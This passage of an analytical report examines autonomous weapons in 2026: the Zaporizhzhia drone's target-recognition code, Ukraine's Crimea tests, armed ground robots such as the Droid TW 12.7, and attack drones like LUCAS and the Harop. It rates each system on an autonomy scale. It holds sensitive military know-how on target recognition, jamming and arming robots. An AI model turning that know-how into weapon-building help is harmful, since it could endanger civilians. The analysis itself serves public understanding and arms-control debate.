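Ukrainian officials say they could read that software because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found terrain images for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the most important evidence, since a drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need to recognise propane tanks. The reporters saw the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, but the public has to rely on the officials for what the code does.

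Neither was the drone that killed the three people, and Meduza points out that the *New York Times* article does not show that drone's wreckage. The officials say the unencrypted computer came from "the Zaporizhzhia attack", which could mean any of the drones in the group. The link between the code and the deaths therefore depends partly on the drones being of the same type, hitting the same city and lacking radio signals. The link is reasonable, especially as Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna before 6 July, and says that Russia has been running such tests in the city since May. Still, the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian government, which is at war with Russia.

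The crash also makes it harder to establish what target, if any, the drone had chosen. Hitting a propane tank would have been evidence of its choice, but it hit a wall, which is evidence only of bad navigation. It may have recognised a tank and been flying towards it, or it may have crashed before it recognised anything. The conclusion that the target was "most likely propane tanks" is an inference from the code and from earlier attacks, in which local air defence officials say Russia aimed at petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres.

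Bondar carefully called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone "outfitted with such a system" caused civilian deaths, which would be true even if the target-selection software played no part in the crash. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, made the broader claim that experts believe these deaths are the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. An AI-written entry in an international incident database, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but people had selected the station and the drone did not strike it.

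Almost certainly nobody was controlling the drone when it killed. It probably carried software for choosing a target, but whether that software had chosen one before the crash is unknown. If the officials have described its code correctly, the drone belongs at step 4, because nobody could have intervened.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine has tested a similar weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, described it in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, a *New York Times* interview published on 31 July 2026. He said the drone chooses targets by itself with no radio connection to a pilot, and that Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not put it into mass production.

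A former defence minister is well placed to know this, and he was acknowledging his own country's use of a weapon that many governments want to ban. But he was not a neutral witness, because in the same interview he named the weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector.

His description puts the drone at step 4 but leaves out most of the details needed to compare it with the other cases. A drone that searches an airbase for parked bombers is much like a Harpy with a camera, but one that searches a road for anything resembling an army truck is much more likely to kill civilians. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because Russia controls the territory, the wreckage and most of the information about who was there.

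Fedorov and the Ukrainian officials in Zaporizhzhia were describing trials. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within a few years.

### Did people already choose the target?

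A sceptic could say that the Zaporizhzhia drone was not really autonomous, because people chose the petrol station and software chose only the aim point. Similarly, a missile that steers towards the middle of a ship rather than its bow has not chosen which ship to attack. If the whole station was the target, a lawyer could argue that the drone was only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

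The objection is weaker if the software recognised propane tanks in general, as it did according to the officials, rather than the tanks at this station. A gas lorry parked across the street or a tank behind a nearby house might also have matched, and the drone could then have hit an object that no person had chosen.

How much the software decided depends on how many such objects were within reach and how far the drone would search. If it could search only the forecourt, and the forecourt had one tank, choosing an aim point was almost the same as choosing a target. The software had a real choice if it could search the whole street. The published accounts don't give the size of the search area, so the objection can't be fully answered.

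Under the UN diplomats' draft, the drone probably counts as an autonomous weapon despite the preset parameters. It also partly fits the ICRC's definition, because the users knew the strike would happen at a particular petrol station but apparently didn't know which object the drone would hit.

The Zaporizhzhia drone therefore belongs at step 4, but that step covers a wide range. Kokhanovskyy says that people near Bakhmut chose an area and let the software decide everything within it, so the sceptic's objection barely applies there. The software had much less to decide in Zaporizhzhia, where people chose a single address and a kind of object.

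The sceptic has a stronger case about the deaths themselves. A pilot with a working video link might have flown round the building, but would then have attacked a petrol station in a city, where people were likely to be standing. A human decision put civilians in danger, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have carried it out. These three deaths are therefore not an example of software mistaking civilians for soldiers.

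The strike does show how much the use of autonomous weapons has changed. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC said that armies mostly used them against military objects, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. The Zaporizhzhia drone met none of those conditions.

### What would prove machine selection

Autonomy is "a matter of programming", Kallenborn told *The Verge*, and a Kargu-2 that picks its own target looks the same as one that a pilot is flying. Showing that software chose the target therefore requires evidence from the drone's computer, although the outside of a drone can rule out a pilot.

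| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no cable spool | Nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch | Whether it was flying to fixed coordinates |
| Camera, computer and terrain images | It could navigate by sight | Whether it also looked for targets |
| Recognition code | Which objects it could detect, and whether it needed a person's approval to attack | Whether that function was switched on |
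| Mission file | The place, area or type of target that people set | What the software chose within those limits |
| Flight log with video | What the drone detected and steered towards, and when | Little, if the log comes from the drone that caused the deaths |

The best proof would be a log from the fatal drone, with video showing that the software detected an object and steered towards it without a command. Investigators would also need a record of who recovered the computer, and where, so that outsiders could be sure it came from that drone. Independent engineers with a working copy of the software could run it on recorded images to see what else it would have attacked. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the officials report having the first three kinds of evidence in the table, but the published accounts mention no log of the fatal drone selecting its target.

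Outsiders can seldom examine a drone's software this closely, partly because a successful attack destroys the evidence. The best-preserved computers come from drones that failed to explode, and those drones usually killed nobody. An army can also encrypt the software. Russia apparently didn't do so in Zaporizhzhia, but it may well start now that the investigation has been published.

One of the warring sides usually holds the wreckage. That side has reason to publicise an enemy's use of autonomous weapons, but also to keep the code secret, since it may want to copy the code or find ways to fool the drone. The side that launched the drone has the mission file and even less reason to share it. The UN panel on Libya complained of extremely limited cooperation with its investigations, and Turkey was among the governments that gave it no detailed answers about arms shipments.

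Drones that can work with or without a pilot are the hardest to classify. An antenna in the wreckage shows that a person could have chosen the target, but the link may have failed, or the operator may have switched to automatic mode. Investigators who look for missing antennas will find drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia but overlook those that chose their own targets while they had a working radio.

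## Armed ground robots

Software that picks its own targets has made much less progress on the ground than in the air. An armed ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a weapon. In nearly every documented attack, a person has steered it by video and decided when to fire, which is step 1 on the working scale. Some carry a machine gun or grenade launcher and return for more ammunition, while others carry explosives and blow up in an enemy dugout.

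The idea of armed ground robots dates back at least to the First World War, when the French army used a remote-controlled vehicle called the Schneider Crocodile, according to Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*. Ukraine demonstrated a gun robot called the Hunter in October 2016, and the robot's creators said two went to the war zone the following January, according to DFRLab's *#MinskMonitor*. Armies had little use for such machines until attack drones made the area near the front too dangerous for trucks and people. In those conditions, sending a slow robot that may not come back is better than sending a soldier.

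### Why people still steer them

Ground robots are harder to steer across a field than aerial drones, which have almost nothing to run into. A ground robot has to get past craters, mud, wire and fallen trees, and if it tips over, nobody can safely go out and right it. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) called it "a misconception" that any drone pilot can sit down and run a mission with a ground robot. Even the latest machine-vision systems struggle with the churned-up ground between the two armies, according to Noone.

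The robot also has a poor view because its camera sits close to the ground, where tall grass or rubble can hide a soldier a few metres away. Crews therefore rely on aerial drones to find targets and obstacles, and a robot working alone would lack the view from above.

Hills and vegetation weaken radio signals near the ground, so a ground robot's control link is easier to lose than a flying drone's. Some crews use fibre-optic cable instead, as Euromaidan Press (2025) reported from the fighting near Pokrovsk. Others use Starlink satellite terminals, which are harder to jam than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, told Noone that Starlink had made recent robot attacks possible but was "not impervious" to jamming. Starlink blocked Russia's military use of its terminals in February 2026, and Russia is working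 with China on cheaper ways to block Ukraine's use of the service.

Jamming pushed armies to put guidance software on flying drones, but it hasn't had the same effect on ground robots. One reason is that a ground robot that loses its link can stop and wait for the signal to come back, whereas a flying drone crashes within seconds. Ground robots are also harder for software to guide, because they may need hours to reach their positions, while an FPV drone only has to be steered through a few hundred metres of clear air. Tollast nevertheless expects Ukraine to "probably crack the problem at scale".

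### The parts of a machine-gun robot

The best-documented gun robot of the war is the Droid TW 12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. It costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The robot is a small, battery-powered tracked vehicle with a motorised mount that turns and tilts an M2 Browning heavy machine gun, so nobody has to stand behind the weapon. The mount holds 300 rounds, enough for less than a minute of continuous fire.

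The operator uses a tablet to steer the robot and to aim and fire its gun. Cameras show the way ahead and whatever the gun is pointing at. The video and commands travel over a radio link with a range of up to 24 km, by the maker's figures. According to Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, a ballistic computer helps with aiming. It works out how high to point the barrel for a target at a given distance.

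DevDroid says the robot can also use AI to set its own course. According to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*, it is unclear how much of the driving or fighting the robot can do by itself. In the operations its crews have described, a person did the shooting.

### Supply runs and combat

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and a record 31,398 in October, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) ("Ground robots complete over 30,000 logistics and evacuation missions in a month for the first time"). The year's total passed 100,000 by 20 August, and the count for the whole of August was more than 25,000. The monthly figures for January to October add up to about 171,000.

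Very few of these missions involved a gun. The ministry describes the October total as logistics and evacuation missions. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the vast majority are simple supply runs, though robots also lay mines, clear them and attack. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up 2% of the robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion.

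If the brigade's 2% applied to every unit, robots would have carried out about 630 combat missions in October. The true number is probably lower, because this brigade does more fighting with robots than most. By early September, Ukrainian soldiers had carried out only "dozens" of assaults with turret-carrying robots, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Both sources could be right if most combat missions involve defensive fire or delivering explosives rather than assaults.

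The mission counts may exaggerate the growth a little. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend those points on equipment, so they have good reason to record every trip. Specialists at Brave1, the state body that runs the equipment marketplace, check the entries, but these checks can't show how many trips went unrecorded in January.

Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground vehicles in the first half of 2026 and wants up to 50,000 by the end of the year, yet in September Noone put the fleet at several thousand. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a unit that sent one robot on 18 supply trips in a month. At that rate, about 1,750 vehicles could have completed all of October's missions. Late deliveries may explain some of the difference, but Ukraine presumably also expects to lose many of the vehicles.

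The vehicles also have little in common. Griessel counts about 550 models from 270 Ukrainian makers, and an officer complained that even the nuts, motors and power connectors differ. This slows repairs and probably also delays autonomy, since developers would have to adapt any self-driving or aiming software to many different machines.

### Four operations

In the robots' best-known mission, a Droid TW 12.7 replaced an infantry post at a contested crossroads for 45 days. It belonged to NC13, a company of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that specialises in combat robots. Aerial drones watched the approaches, and when they confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 km away fired the robot's machine gun. The corps told Washington Technology that the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough and that no Ukrainian soldiers died.

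During its 45 days at the crossroads, the robot moved between several positions and left every two days for maintenance, its commander told Business Insider. Maintenance took four hours at first, then two after the unit bought spare batteries. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that the robot withdrew to cover every evening. If so, it guarded the crossroads for only part of each day, and the unit relied on aerial drones or darkness the rest of the time.

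Other details conflict as well. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet, reports that Russian intelligence never realized it was facing a machine, while UNITED24 Media reports several failed Russian attempts to destroy it. Washington Technology dates the mission to the summer of 2025 and Business Insider to December. The whole mission can't have taken place in December, because *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, described the 45 days as complete on 24 December. NC13 dates only from September, so autumn seems most likely. The mission is credible, since the corps published video of the robot firing, but nobody outside the Ukrainian side has confirmed how many attacks it stopped. In RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, Tollast expected ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry.

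In July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-occupied coast that Ukrainian commandos had raided two years earlier. The robot had a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting, and Bidochko writes that it engaged targets after landing. The brigade thinks this was the first combat mission in which one robot delivered another. The outcome remains unclear, according to Noone, and there is no public account of what the robot hit or whether it came back.

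Also in July, the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment published video of an attack on five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and were hiding in two houses. The attack took place north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region, according to Noone. Two ground robots with heavy machine guns fired on the houses while drones attacked from above. Gwara Media (2026) reports that all five Russians died and that no Ukrainian infantry took part.

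The regiment's drone commander gave more details in Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising that it came from robots. When one of the soldiers ran to a neighbouring building, a heavy drone struck him. Both robots returned undamaged. The aerial drones therefore did at least some of the killing, and the robots' main contribution may have been to pin the soldiers down, which would otherwise have required infantry close to the houses. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the Russian group was small, isolated and not expecting robots.

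In the largest reported robot assault, 28 ground robots from Ukraine's Third Army Corps attacked near Lyman, according to Russian Telegram channels cited by Ukrainian media on 6 November 2026. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two AT-4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight were mobile bombs, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The Russian channels said their side repelled the attack. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, they credited FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air.

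An AT-4 fires one shot, so the 18 robots had 36 shots between them and could do nothing more once they had fired them. None of the 28 could have searched a trench either, which NC13's own soldiers say robots can't do. The plan must have been to destroy the position, drive its defenders out, or simply see how far the robots could get. At Washington Technology's range of $10,000 to $30,000 per vehicle, losing all 28 would have cost between $280,000 and $840,000. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but thinks this won't matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. He may be right that Ukraine can afford the losses, but more robots won't help if the defenders can always see them coming and have enough drones, which are much cheaper.

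Attacks without infantry still need many people. The Kyiv Independent reports that the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 needed just under 100 soldiers to operate about 30 machines, and took days to plan for an hour or two of fighting. After a similar attack near Kupiansk, the unit that carried it out emphasized that dozens of planners, operators and mechanics had been involved, according to UNITED24 Media. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position by themselves for the first time. Experts told The Moscow Times that his statement was mainly a PR move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

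### Other armies

Russia is the only other country with a large fleet of ground robots at war. Its officials say the robots have increased supply deliveries at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026). Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026), but the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was 3,213. Losses in one year can't exceed losses in the whole war, so the two counts must use different rules, perhaps because a hit doesn't always destroy a robot. Neither count separates armed robots from unarmed ones. Russia reportedly uses 32 types, at least 20 of them in combat, but Amir (2026) notes that the number of assault robots is unconfirmed.

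When Russia tested the Uran-9 in Syria in 2018, an unreliable control link severely limited it. The Uran-9 is a ten-tonne tracked vehicle with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. Russian military researchers later reported that operators repeatedly lost contact with it and, among buildings, could control it only from within a few hundred metres. They also reported that it could not fire reliably on the move. In Ukraine, Russia has mostly used smaller and cheaper vehicles such as the Courier.

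The table gives the main systems outside Ukraine and the most advanced use with good public evidence.

| Country | System | Weapon | Status | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Uran-9 | Cannon and missiles | Trials in Syria, 2018 | 1 |
| Russia | Courier | Machine gun or grenade launcher | Used in combat in Ukraine | 1 |
| Israel | Converted M113 troop carriers | Explosives | Used in combat in Gaza | 1 |
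| Israel | Jaguar | Machine gun | In service on the Gaza border since about 2021 | 1, though it can drive itself |
| United States | SWORDS | Machine gun | Sent to Iraq in 2007, with no public record of firing in combat | 1 |
| United States | Vision 60 robot dog | Rifle | Trials, 2024 | 1, with AI-assisted aiming |
| China | Robot dog | Rifle | Shown in an exercise with Cambodia, 2024 | 1 |
| Turkey | Barkan | Machine gun | Trials | 1 |
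| South Korea | Arion-SMET | Machine gun | Trials | 1 |
| South Korea | SGR-A1 fixed sentry gun | Machine gun | Trials on the northern border, 2010 | 1 as tested; the design may allow 3 |

Israel's converted M113s are the crudest machines in the table and among the most destructive. Soldiers pack one of these old armoured troop carriers with explosives, steer it by remote control to a building or street, and detonate it. An M113 can carry tonnes of explosives, compared with about 20 kg for Ukraine's small explosive robots. The harm a ground robot can do evidently depends little on how much AI it contains.

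The American and Chinese robot dogs have attracted far more attention than their military record justifies. There is no firm public evidence that any army has killed anyone with a gun-carrying robot dog. Legs do help on stairs and rubble, and Tollast thinks four-legged robots could in theory cross a battlefield fairly easily.

### Does AI-assisted aiming make a gun autonomous?

"AI-assisted aiming" covers several functions, and most of them leave the choice of target to a person. A ballistic computer only calculates where the bullets will land, as tank computers have done for decades. Detection software goes further and draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a person or vehicle. That may influence the operator, but the gun stays at step 1 as long as a person decides which box to shoot at and pulls the trigger.

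Tracking software brings the gun closer to step 2, the machine-finished attack. The operator marks a target, and the software keeps the gun aimed at it as it moves. Some designs could also wait for the aim to settle before firing. The Pentagon's directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, provided the operator still controls the choice of each target.

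The gun reaches step 3 or 4 when the software is allowed to choose one of the boxes and fire without an order. DoDAAM, the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II fixed gun turret, said in 2015 that it originally built the turret to fire by itself and added a human authorisation step because customers asked for one. Autonomy is easier with a fixed gun because the software doesn't have to drive and the field of view hardly changes.

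The robot on Kinburn Spit had AI-assisted targeting, but its gun was remotely operated, so the available evidence puts it at step 1 or 2. News summaries often omit this distinction. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes the 45-day defence to an AI system that "directly engaged enemy forces", but the unit says an operator fired the gun.

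Self-driving doesn't make a robot an autonomous weapon either. In September 2026 Ukraine began using heavy drones to drop attack robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. 24 Kanal writes that the robots then advance autonomously to set targets. If a person has picked a particular dugout and the robot only finds its way there and explodes, the attack is machine-finished. The robot would be an autonomous weapon if it searched the area for any dugout to attack.

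The strongest reason to worry about automatic guns is that they can select targets repeatedly. An attack drone can hit the wrong target only once, because it destroys itself, but a gun robot with 300 rounds could repeat the same recognition error until someone stopped it or it ran out of ammunition. It would also spend much longer among people than a drone in its final dive, and some of them might be wounded or trying to surrender. At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Those surrenders worked because an operator was watching and could hold fire.

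Ukrainian officers told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything in war. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, said that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide whom to kill because children and elderly people still live near the fighting. Their objection seems sincere, but it applies just as well to flying drones, which Ukraine has tested without pilots over Crimea. Ukraine may therefore be holding back on ground robots as much because the technology is poor as because of principle.

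### Robots that save lives

Ground robots have so far done much more to keep soldiers alive than to kill them. Bidochko argues that Ukraine's fleet "primarily absorbs labor rather than increasing lethality". The 3rd Assault Brigade increased its monthly deliveries by robot from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes in January 2026, and says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead.

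A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed the first six robots sent to rescue him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64 km mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot spent 12 hours fetching a casualty along a route that commanders considered too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. An FPV drone hit the robot on the way, but the wounded man survived. Soldiers attempting either rescue might have lost several of their team.

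The robots have very probably saved hundreds of Ukrainian soldiers, and perhaps thousands, because some of the 171,000 missions replaced trips that soldiers would have made under drone attack. There is no reliable count of the lives saved. The commander of NC13 said that robots replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during an offensive near Lyman in September and October 2026, according to 24 Kanal. Even if that is accurate, most of those infantrymen would have survived without the robots.

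Supply robots also deliver the ammunition that kills people on the other side, and an army that loses fewer soldiers can fight for longer, but the same is true of trucks and field hospitals. Armed ground robots are poor evidence that AI weapons are already a major danger, because few of them fight and people make nearly all the decisions for those that do.

That could change faster than the 2% figure suggests, because crews can arm many supply robots by fitting a turret. The Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. For now, it needs a trained operator and a working communications link for each robot in combat, but Washington Technology expects better autonomy to let one soldier control several.

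## Attack drones and swarms beyond the war in Ukraine

News reports often describe prototype military drones as if troops already used them. An army may have used a drone in combat, have it in service but not yet have used it against an enemy, still be testing it, or only have announced it. These differences matter most for swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, because nearly all the impressive footage of them comes from trials.

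The table sorts the main attack drones outside Ukraine and Russia by how far each has progressed. The last column gives each government's public statements on human approval, which may differ from the orders its troops receive.

| Country | Main system | Status | Step | Stated rule on human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | LUCAS | Used in combat, 2026 | 2, on the public evidence | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; nobody has to approve each target |
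| China | ASN-301 radar hunter | Shown in a 2017 parade; probably in service | 4, against radars | Weapons should stay under human control; no known rule on approving each target |
| China | Jiu Tian drone carrier | Trials | Depends on the drones it carries | As above |
| Israel | Harop | Used in combat by buyers since 2016 | 2 with an operator; 4 if it hunts radars by itself | Human judgement over the weapon's whole life |
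| Turkey | Kargu | In service; combat use reported in Libya | 1 or 2; 4 disputed | No known national rule |
| Iran | Shahed-136 | Used in combat | 2 | No known national rule |
| India | Harop, Nagastra-1 | Harop reportedly used in combat, 2025 | 2 | No known national rule |
| South Korea | Harpy, Warmate | In service | 4 for Harpy, 1 or 2 for Warmate | "Appropriate human involvement" |

### The United States

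The main American attack drone is LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), which the Arizona company SpektreWorks modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Defence Industry Europe reports that it began as an unarmed target for air-defence crews to practise on. A warship in the Gulf launched one for the first time on 16 December 2025, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025). Less than 11 weeks later, American forces were firing them at Iran.

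The drone's main attraction is its price. The Washington Times (2026) puts it at roughly $35,000, against $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. But the drone carries a much smaller warhead and can't replace a Tomahawk against a deep bunker.

The Pentagon is buying smaller attack drones through its Drone Dominance Program, with a goal of more than 200,000 by 2027. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports about 30,000 orders after a first competition and plans for about 60,000 more after a second, which ended in September. Together these would make up less than half the goal, and the full 200,000 would be about a tenth of what Ukraine built in 2024. The drones are improving quickly. All 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second competition reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first reached 10 km.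 Military operators flew them, and nothing in the published results suggests that any drone chose a target.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It absorbed Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China. Replicator was "limping along" by 2025 without steady funding or a permanent home, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon then requested a 2027 budget of $75 billion for drones and defences against them, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported. DAWG's share of the request was $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $226 million it received in 2026.

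That increase looks larger than it is. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, so some of it is probably money that other offices would have spent anyway. The $53.6 billion also depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure separate from the normal defence appropriation. Without that bill, DAWG could be left with $1 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in late November that Congress was "out of time" to pass one. Drones could still get money elsewhere, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*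 recommends an extra $92 billion for priorities including drones, munitions and shipbuilding.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is still only a plan. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress and that the command's start-up money was to come from the same doubtful bill.

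The Pentagon has senior officials review most autonomous weapons before the military develops and deploys them, but it does not require a person to approve each target, according to the Department of Defense. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in urgent cases. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

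In June 2026 a Senate committee approved stricter wording in its draft of the next defence law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that covered systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. Taken literally, the rule on intervention would exclude any weapon that attacks out of radio contact, and perhaps a drone that finishes an attack after jamming cuts its link. The committee probably doesn't intend that, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

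### Attack drones in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command confirmed that day that it had used the LUCAS one-way attack drone in combat for the first time (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). A unit called Task Force Scorpion Strike launched the drones from the ground, according to TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. American forces used aerial attack drones again on 12 July and used explosive sea drones for the first time, according to CNN's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026).

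How much the drones contributed is unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, called them "indispensable" in a briefing to Congress. But according to DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'*, a spokesman would not say how many his forces had fired. More than 100 aircraft took part in the first wave. Iran says it shot down one LUCAS in July and another over the port of Bandar Abbas in October. Iranian state media published a photo of wreckage from the second, but the United States had not confirmed the loss when DeCamp (2026) reported it in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*. Two losses would be unsurprising, since the drone is slow and its makers expect it to be lost.

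There is no public evidence that any attack drone in this war selected its own target. The Shahed-136 flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. People choose the target, which puts the drone at step 2, but it can't detect whether anyone is there when it arrives. Iran has long relied on launching many drones at once instead. In April 2024 it sent about 170 drones towards Israel in one night, along with missiles, and Israel said none of the drones reached its territory.

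LUCAS probably works in much the same way. Army Recognition says it flies from point to point, likely using satellite and inertial guidance. The founder of an American drone company told DefenseScoop that it had probably hit strategic sites such as drone factories, which are fixed targets. The drone also carries some AI, but when senators asked about its role in March, DAWG's director, General Steve Marks, said he could answer only in a classified session.

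The Washington Times writes that LUCAS can complete its route under jamming and carry out a strike "without human oversight". But a drone that flies unsupervised to a place people chose is still finishing an attack they began. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who helped write the Pentagon's directive, told the newspaper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", though some of its functions are autonomous. Her view fits everything published about the drone. She was disagreeing with Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted a clear answer about the AI before the Pentagon rapidly builds and fields more such drones. Kelly's request is still reasonable, because the details are classified and the public can't check them.

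The answer will matter more if the targets are moving. The US Army hopes to use LUCAS against enemy warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). A Shahed-type drone flying at 185 km/h takes about 2.7 hours to cover 500 km. In that time a ship travelling at 20 knots can move 100 km, so coordinates from before the launch would be useless. Either someone has to keep sending the drone new positions over a link that an enemy can jam, or the drone has to recognise the ship by itself. If it is allowed to attack any ship of a certain type, it has moved to step 4.

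### China

China has shown more kinds of drone swarm and drone carrier than any other country, but it has no recent combat record to judge them by. The Jiu Tian is a jet-powered drone with a take-off weight of about 16 tonnes, and Chinese media say it can release around 100 smaller drones in flight. It first flew in December 2025 and has spent its first year in trials. The *Sichuan*, an assault ship with a catapult for launching large drones, began sea trials in November 2025.

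The ASN-301, an older and less famous Chinese weapon, is more clearly autonomous. It appeared in a military parade in 2017 and closely resembles the Israeli Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s. If it works like the Harpy, it picks out enemy radars without a person's approval.

China's stated policy could permit such weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China called some autonomous weapons acceptable as long as they remain under human control. It has not published a rule specifying whether "control" means approving each target, watching the weapon, or only setting its limits before launch.

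### Israel, Turkey, India and South Korea

Israel Aerospace Industries built the Harop as a successor to the Harpy, with an added camera and video link. An operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the dive, so a normal attack is at step 2. The drone reportedly also has an automatic mode for homing on radar signals. The Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, combines a radar detector and a camera in a smaller airframe. Azerbaijan has used the Harop most, against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. One of the first reported strikes hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people, and an operator could have seen the bus before impact.

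Israel has told the UN negotiators that people will always exercise judgement over such weapons, but it counts judgement at every stage of the weapon's life, including design and mission planning, so the original Harpy easily meets its standard.

Turkey's most widely used armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, fires guided weapons at targets its crew picks and then flies home, so it isn't an attack drone in the sense used here. Turkey's main small attack drone is the Kargu. Its maker denies that it can strike by itself, but that denial doesn't bind the Turkish army. In November 2025 another Turkish company, Baykar, reported that its uncrewed fighter, the Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target with a missile in a trial. The trial showed that the aircraft could find and hit another aircraft, but not that it made the decision to fire.

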